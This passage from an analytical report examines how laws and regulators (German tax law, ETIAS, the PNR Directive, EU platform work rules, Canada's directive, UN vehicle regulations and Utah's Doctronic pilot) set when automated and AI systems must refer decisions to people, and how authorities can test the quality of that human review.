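The timing of referrals also affects how long officials can spend on each one. Suppose the system refers 400 files on the last working day before payments go out, and ten officials share them. Officials normally spend half an hour on a referral, so each official's 40 files would take 20 hours. In a day of seven and a half hours, they have about eleven minutes per file. The system's timing has cut the time for review by almost two thirds, without anyone at the authority deciding to do so. The authority can prevent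 this by capping the number of referrals per official and holding payments until someone has had time to read the file.

Some systems go ahead with their proposed decision if nobody answers a referral. If the agent pays the proposed €400 whenever an official has not replied within 48 hours, the unanswered referrals end as solely automated decisions, even though the records show that the system contacted a person. An authority that counts all 1,000 referred applications as reviewed by a human would be wrong to include these.

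### Automation bias

Even an official with the whole file and enough time may accept a wrong proposal because a machine made it. Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act defines this "automation bias" as "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" of a high-risk system. It particularly mentions systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, which fits the benefits system's referrals. The Act's requirement that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias is rather weak, because someone can remember all their training on it and still approve proposals too readily.

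Experiments suggest that the design of the task considerably affects whether people correct an AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they viewed AI more favourably. In the benefits office, accepting a proposal might take one click, while changing the award might mean filling in a new form and writing a justification. The authority could remove much of this difference in effort by requiring a short reason for either choice.

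The evidence of automation bias is weaker for professionals doing their own work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four studies without it used experts working on tasks from their own field. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. In studies with experts on realistic tasks, any automation bias was much weaker. This is encouraging for trained benefits officials, who also know that their decisions can affect whether someone can pay rent.

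But expertise doesn't remove automation bias, which accounted for nearly half of the clinicians' errors in the knee-scan experiment that Bauer cites, although they may still have got most scans right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

Studies may disagree partly because researchers measure the bias differently. An official who approves a wrong award may have trusted the system too much or made the same mistake independently. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computational pathology, describes a measure that separates the two by counting the cases in which a person first reaches the right answer and then abandons it for the system's wrong one. An authority could use the same measure, but only if officials record their own view before they see the system's proposal.

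*Stuck on Suggestions* also describes earlier findings on time pressure as ambiguous, with effects that may depend on the task. The official with eleven minutes per file may therefore be no more inclined to trust the system than a colleague with thirty, but the shorter time still makes it harder to open the payslip and check the income.

### Whether a system that reports doubt makes reviewers more careful

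Self-triggered review differs from most of these experiments because a referral tells the official that something may be wrong, which might counteract automation bias. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a version of this idea with clinicians, in which the AI gives no answer when its answer might harm the person's decision and leaves the person to decide alone. This partly reduced the damage that inaccurate AI advice did to the clinicians' treatment decisions. However, when clinicians knew that the AI had abstained, they made significantly more false negative errors, meaning that they missed problems.

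So a report of doubt can change which mistakes people make. The clinicians may have taken the AI's silence as a sign that it had found nothing, although the experiment does not establish this. A benefits official who reads "the system could not establish hardship" could similarly conclude too quickly that there is none. The authority would have to test its wording to find out whether this happens.

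*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) supports that caution. It varied what people were told when an AI passed them a case in a wildlife conservation task. Telling them that the AI had deferred and showing them its prediction both affected their accuracy, but in different ways. The benefits system's referrals usually include both its uncertainty and its preferred answer. A provider that tested only one of these messages would not know how officials respond to both together.

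Both studies also cast doubt on a convenient way to test such systems, in which researchers collect people's decisions and the AI's decisions separately and then calculate how well they would do together. This method assumes that people work the same way after a referral as they do alone. The benefits example relied on an even more generous assumption, that officials correct every error in the files they receive.

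It is harder to determine whether reports of doubt make people less careful about everything else. In the benefits system, officials reviewing a referred file may trust the figures that the system did not flag, such as the income on the misread payslip. Officials auditing unreferred files may expect to find nothing wrong because the system reported no doubts about them. Both effects are plausible because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, people in aviation and monitoring tasks have overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag. But that evidence comes from automation without AI, and it does not show that people would have been more careful if the system had never reported doubts.

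To settle this, researchers could give two groups of officials the same files and the same proposals, but show only one group the system's doubts about some of the files. If that group missed more errors in the unmarked files than the other group did, reports of doubt would have made them less careful. An experiment on identifying aircraft, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), includes part of this design. Participants classify an aircraft, then receive advice from an AI or a human analyst with high or low confidence, and the advice is right or wrong at random. But they receive advice in every round, so the experiment doesn't test what people do when a system raises no concern. None of these experiments settles the question, and an authority should not assume that officials will stay as vigilant on other cases when a system reports doubt about some.

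### How an authority can test its own reviewers

The override rate, the proportion of proposals that officials change, is the easiest figure to collect, and the Dutch draft suggests it as a starting point for further investigation. If officials change only 60 proposals when 210 of the referred applications contain errors, they leave at least 150 errors in place. Adding the 90 missed cases gives at least 240 wrong decisions, or 2.4% of all applications, compared with 3% without any review.

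A high override rate does not prove that review is good either. The Dutch draft also warns of algorithmic aversion, in which people trust an algorithm too little, and a system that often flags its own proposals as uncertain might encourage this. Suppose officials correct 150 of the 210 errors but also wrongly change 150 proposals that were right. That leaves 60 of the original errors and adds 150 new ones. With the 90 missed cases, the total is 300 wrong decisions, the same as without the 500 hours of review.

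To tell these situations apart, the authority needs files whose correct outcome it already knows. The Dutch draft recommends "mystery shopping", in which the organisation inserts misleading data or outputs and checks whether reviewers notice. For self-triggered review, the most useful test files would contain an error in a part that the system did not flag. If officials catch 45 of 50 planted errors when the referral points to them, but only 15 of 50 when it points elsewhere, they are checking what the system flagged rather than reviewing its decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends using known-wrong cases in training as well, and making sure that staff who are measured on how many files they finish are not penalised for overriding the system.

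The Dutch draft also suggests mixing in randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select, so that reviewers cannot blindly trust its output. This works best if officials don't know which files the system referred, since otherwise they may relax when they open a random one. But few unreferred files contain errors, so officials would mostly learn that such files are fine, which could make them less alert. Planted errors test officials' attention much better, though random files are a good way to monitor the trigger.

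## Laws that fix when a machine must call a person

Since January 2017, German law has allowed software to assess income tax without an official, provided that officials also review some randomly selected returns. The EU's rules on travel authorisations and airline passenger data likewise let software pick out cases for officials. The EU's platform work directive and a Canadian government directive instead reserve certain decisions to people, whatever the software's output. All these rules were written for decisions involving software and specify when a person must take part, which the AI Act mostly leaves to providers.

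### German income tax

Section 155(4) of Germany's Fiscal Code allows the revenue authorities to assess tax fully automatically, using the return and any other information they hold, unless there is cause for an official to handle the case personally. Section 88(5) allows them to use software, called a risk management system, to gauge whether a return needs further investigation. Article 22(2)(b) of the GDPR accepts this kind of authorising law as a basis for automated decisions, provided its safeguards are suitable.

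*Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the audit office of the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz), describes a filter that searches the data in each income tax return for signs that the state might lose tax. If the filter finds none, the software can issue the tax notice without any official learning what the return contained. If it finds something, such as an item declared for the first time or a figure far from last year's, it produces notes for an official, who is generally expected to deal only with those notes.

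Section 88(5) sets four minimum conditions for such a system:

- officials comprehensively review a sufficient number of randomly selected cases;
- officials review the cases that the system flags;
- officials can select cases for comprehensive review themselves;
- the authorities regularly check whether the system is meeting its objectives.

If the same law governed the benefits authority, the duty to review flagged cases would cover only the 1,000 referred applications. The other conditions would let people examine applications among the remaining 9,000. An official who hears that a large employer has changed its payslips could pull the files of that employer's staff, even if the system had accepted them with high confidence. A random draw could reveal errors that no official suspected, and officials could use those errors to correct the filter during the regular checks.

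Taxpayers can also bring in an official. Under section 150(7), a return that may lead to a fully automated assessment must include a field in which taxpayers can explain why they think an official should look at it. Filling in that field counts as cause for personal handling. The field matters because data that an employer sends to the tax office count as the taxpayer's own unless the taxpayer contradicts them there. Someone whose employer reported €52,000 in wages instead of €50,000 can use the field to have an official handle the return before the assessment, whereas the right to human intervention under the GDPR usually helps only afterwards. The field also makes up for section 91(2) of the Code, which lets the authorities skip the usual hearing before they issue automated decisions.

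The field is less useful when the taxpayer can't anticipate the mistake. If the software misreads a correct return, the taxpayer learns of the error from the tax notice.

Outsiders know little about how the filter selects cases, because the Fiscal Code forbids publishing the details of a risk management system if this could jeopardise consistent and lawful taxation. This is sensible, because people who knew that the filter ignored deductions below a certain amount would claim just under it. But secrecy also prevents taxpayers and researchers from checking whether the filter unfairly targets some groups or overlooks others. *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, a book chapter on the reform, presents the risk management system as a means of upholding the principle that German authorities must investigate the facts. Because the details are secret, the public has to rely largely on auditors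 to find out whether the system upholds that principle.

### What auditors found in Rhineland-Palatinate

The statute requires a "sufficient" number of random reviews but gives no figure. Tax offices in Rhineland-Palatinate make more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year. The state's tax administration first set the random quota at 3%, then cut it to 2% from the 2018 tax year to match the other German states. The cut lowered the number of returns selected from roughly 39,000 to 26,000 a year and required no change in the law.

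The quality of the reviews was a bigger problem than their number. Auditors from the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz examined 488 randomly selected assessments and found processing defects in 293, or 60%. That figure includes cases in which officials had failed to establish the facts, so it is not the share of tax bills that were wrong. Officials had tried to establish the facts in only one case in five. When a claim looked doubtful, they skipped even simple checks, such as the distance between the taxpayer's home and workplace. On balance, the tax offices had set the tax more than €175,000 too low, or about €360 per assessment.

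The auditors could see no difference in scope or depth between these reviews and ordinary ones, in which officials only had to address the filter's notes. The law required a comprehensive review, but nobody had defined what that involved. Officials who spend most of their time responding to a machine's notes will probably struggle to review a file that has none.

The tax administration replied that officials had handled most of these cases before it trained them in the purpose of random selection, and that they had since begun to change more of the randomly selected returns. That may be true, but audit offices in Bavaria and Berlin had reported similar problems, so a purely local explanation is unlikely.

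Poor random reviews also weaken the checks on the filter itself, because the working groups of the federal and state governments that decide how to adjust its rules use data mostly from the random cases. The benefits authority could have the same problem. Suppose its officials audit 300 unreferred files that contain 3 errors, but skim them and find only 1. The authority would estimate that the system misses 30 errors when it really misses 90, and it might loosen the trigger as a result.

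The auditors wanted written standards requiring officials to check every item on the return, whatever its size, ask for receipts and record their reasoning. They also wanted supervisors to sign off the random cases. The tax administration agreed to review its instructions, but said that a sign-off for all random cases did not fit the signing rules that the federal and state governments were drawing up. An agency can therefore comply with a statutory duty to sample for years and learn very little from the sample. A regulator that accepts random audits as evidence of oversight under Article 14 should ask how reviewers carry them out as well as how many files they open.

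A 2% sample would be small for the benefits authority. It would produce 200 files, about 180 of them unreferred, and those 180 would contain about 2 of the 90 missed errors. With 1.3 million returns, the same percentage would yield plenty of cases. Whether a sample is sufficient therefore has to depend on how many cases the system handles and how rare its errors are.

German tax offices are now adding AI to the process that selects tax returns for human review. North Rhine-Westphalia started testing a self-developed tool in four offices in May 2025 and added four more that October, according to *Nordrhein-Westfalen weitet Pilotprojekt aus* (2026), an article in the tax advisers' journal Gestaltende Steuerberatung. The tool recognises patterns and identifies returns that need no review, so that simple returns from employees can be processed without one. The state planned to use it in all its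 offices from spring 2026 and is also developing it for the rest of Germany.

A risk filter usually lets a return through because it has detected no risk, whereas the new tool actively classifies a return as not needing human review. Section 88(5) does not prevent this. Its conditions predate the use of such tools but suit them well, because random selection works even if nobody understands how the tool reached its result. The conditions do not settle whether the tool may change its own criteria. The requirement of regular checks implies that people should notice such a change, but not that they must approve it first.

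### Travel authorisations

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), the scheme for visa-free visitors, applies from a date that the European Commission sets, which in January 2025 it had yet to do, according to immigrazione.it (2025). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) lays down when the central system may decide alone and when it must involve officials. In the text as it stood at the end of 2020, an application goes through these steps:

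1. The system checks that the form is complete and the fee paid.
2. It compares the applicant's data with EU databases, Europol and Interpol data, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. It also checks how the applicant answered certain background questions.
3. If it finds no match (a "hit"), it issues the authorisation automatically.
4. If it finds a hit, staff at a central unit have 12 hours to check whether the data really correspond. If they don't, the staff delete the hit, and the system issues the authorisation.
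5. If the data do correspond, or doubts remain about the applicant's identity, officials in a member state decide.

If an applicant answers "yes" to one of the background questions and there is no other hit, the application goes directly to national officials. The officials must normally decide within 96 hours of its submission.

*Regulation (EU) 2021/1152 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) later changed the conditions under which ETIAS can consult the other databases. A hit can arise where "all or some of the data" correspond, according to the text on EU Monitor. The central unit's check is therefore important, because a shared name and year of birth could otherwise hold up an innocent traveller.

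Most of this trigger consists of facts that someone can look up, such as whether a passport appears on a list of stolen documents. But it also includes risk indicators, which officials write to describe the kinds of traveller they associate with security, illegal immigration or epidemic risks. These indicators use characteristics that include nationality, education and occupation. The European Union's rules about the human decision are much stricter for them. National officials may never decide automatically because an applicant matches a risk indicator, and they must assess the risks individually in every case.

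Two other kinds of hit require the national unit to refuse the application. One is a passport listed in the Schengen Information System as lost, stolen or invalidated, and the other is an alert refusing the applicant entry. An official checks that the data match but has no power to reach a different result. That check would not meet the ICO's criteria for meaningful involvement, which include the authority to alter the decision. Mandatory refusal is easier to defend for a stolen passport than for a refusal alert, which may rest on another country's contestable judgement about the traveller.

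Officials may also have to consult other member states whose data caused the hit. Those states have 60 hours to reply. A negative opinion from any one of them means refusal, and silence counts as a positive opinion. This default favors the applicant, because a state that wants to stop someone has to give reasons. It is also safer than the earlier example in which an agent pays its proposed award if no official replies within 48 hours, because a national official still makes the ETIAS decision if a consulted state doesn't reply.

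The record-keeping rules are good too. The application file must show which staff member assessed the risk, when, and with what data, and that person must record the justification for issuing or refusing the authorisation. If the Dutch tax authority had kept files like these, it could more easily have shown its regulator that people meaningfully assessed the cases its software selected.

But the rules on examining applications do not provide for random selection, and they give officials no task when there is no hit. If a name on the watchlist is misspelled so badly that the system finds no match, it authorises travel and nobody at ETIAS sees the file. This is tolerable because an authorisation does not guarantee entry, and border guards still examine the traveller on arrival, whether or not there was a hit. The benefits authority has no such second check once it has paid.

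### Air passengers and the ban on self-learning criteria

Under the Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive of 2016, airlines send booking data to a unit in each member state that looks for people involved in terrorism or serious crime. The data include names, itineraries and payment details. Software compares them with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria". Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for constitutional law scholarship, quotes the European Commission's explanation that such criteria pick out passengers who fit abstract profiles. The criteria are meant to find suspects the police don't yet know.

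Article 6(5) of the directive requires a person to review every positive match individually, by non-automated means, before a police force or other authority acts on it. Passengers who produce no match travel without this review. Article 7(6) forbids those authorities from basing a decision that seriously affects someone solely on the automated processing.

In June 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the directive in *Ligue des droits humains* (case C-817/19), after a Belgian human rights organisation challenged Belgium's law implementing it. The Court let the directive stand but limited how states may use it. Human review clearly mattered to the outcome. The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019 reviewers had found that at least five of every six people the software identified were wrongly matched. It required clear and objective rules for reviewers and held that their conclusion must prevail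 over the software's.

The Court also ruled out self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process" (quoted in Verfassungsblog). That process includes the criteria and their weighting. For example, officials might decide that the software should flag passengers who book at the last minute and pay in cash on a particular route. If most confirmed matches had flown from one city, the ruling would not allow a self-learning system to start giving that city more weight without human intervention or review.

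The court gave three reasons. The directive requires pre-determined criteria, and criteria that the system rewrites as it runs are not pre-determined. Such systems may also be so opaque that no one can understand why they flagged a passenger, which would defeat the purpose of individual review. And a passenger who cannot find out why they were flagged may be deprived of the effective remedy in court that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees.

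### How far the judgment reaches beyond passenger data

When the system in the benefits example stopped referring files from self-employed applicants, it changed its own criteria without human review, which is the situation the Court described. If the judgment applied to benefits, the authority would have to turn off the system's ability to change its criteria or have a person approve each change.

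The argument from the word "pre-determined" does not easily extend to Article 14 of the AI Act or Article 22 of the GDPR, because neither contains such a requirement. The AI Act allows systems to keep learning after sale within limits that the provider has assessed. Legislators adopted that text two years after the judgment, so it is hard to read a general ban on self-learning triggers into the Act.

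The other two reasons also apply outside air travel. An official who doesn't know why the system referred a file will find it difficult to review, whether the file concerns a flight or a housing allowance. If an opaque system picks out an applicant for a fraud investigation, the applicant needs to know why in order to challenge the selection. The Charter binds national authorities when they implement EU law, which they often do when they process personal data under the GDPR. In the case note *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, Kuşkonmaz expects the judgment to begin a new phase in the debate about the automated analysis of personal data in general.

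Still, a court could reasonably be less strict with a benefits authority. The PNR Directive exposes huge numbers of travellers to screening without any suspicion against them, which the Court treated as a serious interference with privacy. Benefit applicants hand over their data because they want a decision on their claim. A referral that only leads an official to read the file more carefully is also less threatening than one that may lead to police meeting a traveller at the gate. A court would be more likely to follow *Ligue des droits humains* if the benefits authority's trigger selected people for fraud investigations.

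The Court's rule is also narrower than its reasoning. The rule prohibits systems that can change without human intervention or review. If developers train a model on last year's cases and people test and approve it before use, it does not change on its own, so the ban appears not to cover it. Yet a large neural network is no easier to understand after its developers freeze it, and the Court's reasoning casts doubt on any trigger whose matches people cannot explain. Reading the judgment as a ban only on unsupervised change is safer as a statement of the law, but an authority that relies on this reading should still make sure that its officials can find out why a file reached them.

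The judgment also does not help much with missed cases. The Court was concerned with people whom the software wrongly flagged, and careful review of flagged cases can correct those mistakes. In the benefits system, the 90 applicants' errors went uncorrected because the system did not flag them. A provider could meet all the Court's requirements for human reviewers and still leave all 90 errors in place.

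### Decisions that the law reserves to people

Lawmakers can also list decisions that a person must take regardless of the system's confidence score. Article 10(5) of the EU's Platform Work Directive does this for companies such as Uber that organise work through an app. It requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, and any other decision of equivalent detriment. Even if fraud software puts the probability that a driver has cheated at 99.9%, a person must decide whether to suspend the account. The temporary automatic blocks for which the Dutch regulator fined Uber would clearly fall under this rule.

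The software can still choose which drivers the person hears about, and it can present them in a bad light. The rule therefore protects drivers against automatic suspension but not against a reviewer who approves every proposal. The directive partly addresses this by requiring overseers to have the competence, training and authority to override these systems, and by protecting them from dismissal for doing so. At least every two years, platforms must also involve workers' representatives in evaluating how automated decisions affect workers.

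What counts as equivalent detriment will be unclear in some cases. For example, a platform could leave a driver's account open while its software sends the driver very few jobs. This looks equivalent to a suspension in terms of lost income, but no single step resembles one, and the driver may have trouble proving that it happened.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. If a state is late, drivers generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company, so they have to use the GDPR in the meantime.

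Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a binding policy for federal departments rather than a statute, classifies whole systems instead of types of decision. Before a department uses an automated system, it must complete a questionnaire that assigns the system an impact level from I to IV, depending on how serious and lasting the system's effects may be. Systems at levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement, but at levels III and IV, where the effects are severe and hard to reverse, a person must make the final decision.

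This leaves little room for self-triggered review at the upper levels. If the benefits system were rated level II, it could decide all 10,000 applications alone. At level III, officials would have to decide all of them, including the 9,000 that the system would not have referred. A department short of staff would be tempted either to let officials approve cases with little scrutiny or to answer the questionnaire so as to keep the system at level II. But a fixed category is easy for an outsider to check, because anyone who knows the system's level knows whether a person should have made the decision, and no one can determine that from a confidence score.

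### Who controls the trigger

The laws differ most in what they provide for the cases that no machine flags.

| Law | Who decides when a person is needed | Can people pick cases independently? | Do people sample unflagged cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Fiscal Code | Revenue authorities design the filter; taxpayers can also ask for an official in the return | Yes, by statute | Yes, through random selection from all cases |
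| ETIAS | Legislators list the databases and questions; officials write the risk indicators | The examination rules do not provide for it | The examination rules do not provide for it |
| PNR Directive | National units set the criteria and must review them regularly | Yes, on a reasoned request in a specific case | No requirement |
| Platform Work Directive | Legislators, by type of decision | A person takes every listed decision | No, but platforms evaluate their systems' effects at least every two years |
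| Canada's directive | The government defines the levels; each department assesses its own system | A person decides every case at levels III and IV | Unnecessary at levels III and IV; no fixed quota below them |

Lawmakers have good reason to require random sampling in administrative decisions and to be wary of it in policing. If police questioned a random 2% of air passengers to test their software, they would subject thousands of people to suspicion for the sake of quality control. For a tax return or a benefit application, a random review usually requires little more from the person than a receipt, and it may help them if the reviewer finds that the authority owes them money.

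The German statute is the best model for the benefits authority because it allows for cases the filter misses by letting both officials and taxpayers bypass it. It has two weaknesses that the other laws could help to fix. First, it does not reserve any harmful decision for people, so a large tax demand can go out automatically if the filter flags no risk. A rule like the one for platform workers would send every such demand to an official. Second, it does not expressly prevent a learning filter from changing its own criteria, which *Ligue des droits humains* forbids for passenger data. German lawmakers could add both rules and still allow automatic assessment of the simple returns that make up most of the workload.

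## Approved products that hand over to a person: automated cars and medical AI

The laws on tax and travel authorisation set out when software must involve an official, but they include little about testing that trigger before anyone relies on it. Car regulators do test it, and when they approve a car that drives itself on a motorway and sometimes prompts the driver to take over, they also approve how it does so. In medicine, Utah is trying out an AI system that renews prescriptions and passes difficult requests to doctors, and an X-ray system sold in Europe reports some normal images without a radiologist. The car rules are the most exact of the three, and they allow for the possibility that the driver may not respond.

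### How an automated car hands over

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes international vehicle rules. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer, accelerate and brake on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic. The version in force since 4 January 2023 allows speeds of up to 130 km/h. According to the Council of the EU, further amendments were on the forum's agenda for June 2026, so some details may have changed.

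The manufacturer must declare the types of situation in which the car will call the driver, and a testing organisation assesses whether the system meets the requirements. The regulation calls the request a "transition demand". A handover goes like this:

1. The system detects a reason to hand over. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, it must ask early enough that the car could still stop before the exit if the driver never responded. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or bad weather, or for a fault, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem.
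2. It shows a visual signal and adds a sound or a vibration. It also shuts off any film or game on the car's own screens. Meanwhile it keeps driving.
3. After four seconds at the latest, it escalates the warning, which must now include a vibration unless the car is stationary.
4. If the driver takes hold of the wheel, the system checks that they are attentive, for example by looking at the road, before it switches off. The driver can also take over by steering or braking firmly enough.
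5. If the driver does not respond, the system starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. It brings the car to a standstill with the hazard lights on, in the safest place it can reach, and aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s².

The system may skip the wait if it or the car has a severe failure.

At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs another 160 metres to stop if it brakes at about 4 m/s². Unless it slows down first, it must therefore ask the driver to take over while it is still at least 520 metres from a planned exit. Obstacles can appear suddenly at a much shorter distance, and the regulation requires the sensors to detect them only 150 metres ahead at this speed. The driver could not respond in time, so the car has to deal with the obstacle alone. It can stop within the 150 metres if it brakes at 5 m/s², which takes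 about 130 metres.

The car must also check throughout the journey that the driver could respond to a transition demand. It must issue one if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It may treat the driver as available only if at least two separate signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, have confirmed this in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. If a driver fell asleep at 130 km/h, the car could take about a minute to stop. By comparison, the benefits system referred files without checking whether officials had time to read them.

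A recorder in the car must log every transition demand and the reason for it. It must also log driver overrides, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions, minimum risk manoeuvres and severe failures. Each entry must include the date, the time to within a second and the software version. The data must survive a crash, and the recorder must be protected against tampering.

These records can help investigators find cases where the system may have failed to issue a transition demand when it should have. Investigators can look for times when the car braked in an emergency, or the driver took over, without a transition demand beforehand. This does not prove a mistake, since some emergencies call for braking rather than a handover, and drivers sometimes take over because they feel like driving.

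The regulation is also stricter than the AI Act about later changes. A manufacturer must notify the approval authority of every modification to an approved vehicle type, and the authority, not the manufacturer, decides whether the change requires further tests or a new approval.

### Who is responsible once the car has asked

UN Regulation No. 157 sets requirements for the vehicle and leaves criminal liability to each country. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls the person in the driving position a "user-in-charge" while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged and they are not controlling the car. Under section 47, this person commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, an overview by the law firm SHMA, explains that a company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for the driving instead. The user-in-charge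 remains responsible for things such as maintenance and for resuming control when notified, according to a briefing by the road safety group PACTS (2024).

Section 48, in UK Parliament's *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), removes this immunity for acts that take place after the car has issued a transition demand and the transition period has ended. Suppose this period is ten seconds. If the car drifts into another vehicle six seconds after the demand, the user-in-charge is not criminally liable for the way it drove. If it does so after twelve seconds, they no longer have immunity, even if they never touched the wheel, although a prosecutor would still have to prove an offence.

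The Act also protects a driver who takes over a car that is already in trouble. If something the car did earlier leads to an offence, the driver is not liable as long as they then drove as well as could reasonably be expected of a careful and competent driver. A similar rule could protect an official who receives a badly prepared file an hour before a deadline.

If the car should have issued a request for help but didn't, the countdown never starts, so the user-in-charge keeps the immunity and the company remains responsible for how the car drove. This is sensible because the person in the seat had no reason to intervene, and the company built the mechanism that triggers the request.

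The rule could also give companies a reason to make their cars issue demands too often, since a demand can move responsibility to the user. Section 48 limits this by counting only demands that comply with the authorisation requirements. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* points out that the authorisation must specify where and in what circumstances the car can drive itself. A court could therefore compare a demand with those terms. The definition of a user-in-charge did not come into force when the Act received royal assent in May 2024, because Parliament left ministers to bring it into force later.

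### Cars with nobody to ask

On 24 June 2026, the UNECE forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are set out in two parallel texts, a Global Technical Regulation and a UN Regulation on vehicle approval. The final amendments gave the UN Regulation the number 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules.

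These rules rely less on a fixed sequence of warnings. Under the proposed technical regulation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a manufacturer must write a safety case, a documented argument that its system can safely perform the entire driving task. It must support this with simulations, track tests and real-road tests, run a safety management system, and monitor and report on its vehicles after they go on sale. Because a car with no driver cannot depend on someone taking the wheel within ten seconds, the regulators asked for more evidence that the car can manage without a driver.

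### AI prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, an AI system from Doctronic began processing prescription renewals for patients in Utah. It operates under a temporary waiver, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite the word "draft" in its title. In it, the state's licensing division promises not to take action against the company for renewals that only a licensed professional could normally authorise. The state did not approve the system as a medical product, and under the agreement the waiver is not an endorsement or approval.

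The system may also need federal approval. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report, the US Food and Drug Administration is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical decisions. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked for the agency's permission.

The system may renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It may not start a treatment, change one or renew a controlled substance. The agreement lists the permitted drugs, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* puts their number at 191. Many are fairly harmless, such as vitamin D and allergy tablets, but a mistake with the blood thinners on the list, apixaban and rivaroxaban, could be serious.

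The system must refer a request to a doctor if:

- a pharmacy database shows a more recent prescription, for example with a different dose;
- it detects conflicting information;
- the case falls outside clinical guidelines or is more complex than a predetermined threshold allows;
- the patient's condition suggests a complication from the medicine.

Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor, so a case the system misses may still reach one. The first trigger is close to a fixed rule that anyone could check, but the threshold for complexity is much vaguer, and the agreement gives no figure for it. If the system cannot confirm the patient's identity or read the label on their medicine, it declines the request and gives them an email address for technical support instead of referring them to a doctor.

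The agreement is less clear than the car rules about what happens when nobody answers. Withholding the renewal by default isn't always safe, because a patient who runs out of a blood thinner over a long weekend has a higher risk of a stroke. Doctronic promises immediate attention from a doctor in urgent cases, but its escalation protocols set no deadline for non-urgent ones.

#### How many cases doctors check

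For the first 250 patients, doctors review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every decision afterwards. From then on, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check on 10% of cases, which would be far weaker than the full review in the signed agreement.

Reviewing this many patients is enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. If the system made a dangerous mistake for one patient in 1,000, the chance of at least one such mistake would be only about 22% among the first 250 patients and about 71% among all 1,250. Reviewers therefore have to find most of the rare problems through the monthly sample, after patients already have their medicine.

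Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of these recommendations. When that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of them found the renewal appropriate. The system did not approve the other 28%. Doctors agreed with 69% of those decisions and thought the other 31% were too cautious.

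At these rates, the system would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests, including about 20 that neither doctor would approve. Once doctors stop reviewing renewals in advance, those 20 prescriptions would go to the pharmacy before any doctor saw them. Some might be harmless, since a doctor may withhold approval only to learn more. But the true number of errors could also be higher, because the doctors judged each case on the information the AI had gathered and could easily miss a side effect it failed to ask about. They also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. The American College of Physicians argues that agreement rates alone do not show that the system is safe to use independently.

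The cautious referrals raise a different problem, because reducing them would mean loosening the referral threshold after the state had agreed to it. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. Eliminating all the referrals that doctors considered unnecessary would cut referrals from 280 to about 190 per 1,000, which may well be an improvement. The agreement lets the state's AI office amend Doctronic's plan in writing, but the plan already provides for regular updates to "safety parameters", so it is unclear whether the company would need permission to loosen the threshold.

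#### The dispute over the next phases

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the arrangement only after it had begun. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the arrangement. The state refused, saying that a doctor still reviewed every renewal and that the system must prove consistently safe before the next phase (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). This answers concerns about the first phase well, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to renewals without a doctor.

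The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents about three months after the launch. Outside testers had found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate misuse. After seven months, the programme was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare. Its results so far therefore come from a system in which a doctor reviews every renewal. Utah nevertheless expanded the wider programme in October 2026 by approving three more health pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

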